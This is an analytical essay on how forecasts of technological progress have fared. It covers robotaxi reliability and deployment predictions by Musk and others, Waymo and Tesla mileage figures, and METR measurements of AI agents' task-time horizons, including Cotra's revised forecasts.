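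His main mistake was underestimating how good the technology had to be. He concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" was much larger than it looked from outside, so the technology needed more doublings than he had assumed. The bets were also hard to judge from technical progress alone, because they depended on opening in ten cities, which takes permits, money and demand. He considered the pandemic a major setback as well. In 2023 his new median forecast for service in ten of the 50 largest cities was early 2026, about two and a half years away. By the end of 2025 Waymo was running paid driverless services in five of them.

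Elon Musk's forecasts missed by far more. In April 2019 he predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. By autumn 2026 the company had registered 736 in Texas. Musk had expected a software update to turn customers' cars into robotaxis, so he misjudged reliability rather than the number of cars. Even at the start of 2022, the tracker showed 128 miles per critical disengagement, 8.6 doublings below Roth's target. To close that gap in a year, M would have had to double every six weeks. So either the growth rate implied by Musk's forecast was wrong, or he had a much lower target in mind.

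In January 2026 Musk said that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data. That figure measures effort (E), and converting it to reliability (M) requires the exponent a in M = kE^a. Tesla claimed 1.6 billion miles of data in 2024, when M was 273. If data were the only thing that improved the cars, 10 billion miles would raise M to about 680 with a = 0.5 and to about 1,700 with a = 1. Reaching 48,000 would also take better designs, so the mileage alone isn't enough to forecast a date.

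Forecasts of deployment are just as sensitive to the growth rate. *Autonomous vehicle timeline* estimated that Waymo's cars drove 27 million autonomous miles in 2024 and that all companies' self-driving cars together drove one in 30,000 US miles. It then used two growth rates to project when self-driving cars would do nearly all the driving. If mileage tripled every year, as the author thought it had from 2014 to 2019, this would happen around 2034. If mileage grew 75% a year, the average from 2014 to 2024, it would happen around 2044.

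The faster rate was higher than its own data supported. Growth from 100,000 miles to 8 million in five years is 2.4-fold a year, and using that rate would move the date to about 2036. From 2019 to 2024, mileage grew by only 28% a year. Waymo's driverless cars then covered more than 114 million miles in 2025, over four times the 2024 estimate, but their mileage hardly grew between the first and second quarters of 2026. It is too early to judge either forecast, but no single growth rate fits these figures. Both forecasts also assume exponential growth almost until every car drives itself, although adoption will probably slow as the last people switch.

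For software agents, by contrast, recent forecasts have been too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour in February 2025. At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, the best horizon a year later would have been a little over three hours. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with the lower end of the 95% interval above five hours. *METR Time Horizons* recognised the faster trend, with a doubling every three or four months, but predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. So far, METR's study of Anthropic shows growth speeding up instead.

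Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors forecast, also underestimated the pace. On 14 January 2026, her median prediction was that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The best model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Her median required a doubling time of just under six months, slightly faster than the long-run trend. In February, after METR's result for Opus 4.6, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already seemed much too conservative, and raised her guess to over 100 hours.

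The growth rate was her main error. At 89 days per doubling, a five-hour horizon in late November 2025 would grow to about 115 hours by the end of 2026. METR published the revised data behind that faster rate two weeks after her forecast, but its original data already showed horizons doubling every 109 days since 2024, which would have given about 65 hours. No one can check the end-of-2026 figure directly, because METR's tasks don't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

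The definition may also stop working for tasks this long. Cotra points out that people can rarely split a one-hour programming task, but usually divide a year-long project among many workers, each with tasks of a few weeks. If agents could do the same, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could contribute to projects of almost any size, and its measured horizon would grow faster than exponentially. A colleague suggested measuring how long a task takes a large team instead of one person. Cotra doubts that agents will be able to split every project, because dividing six months of work into pieces that need no wider context might itself take two months.
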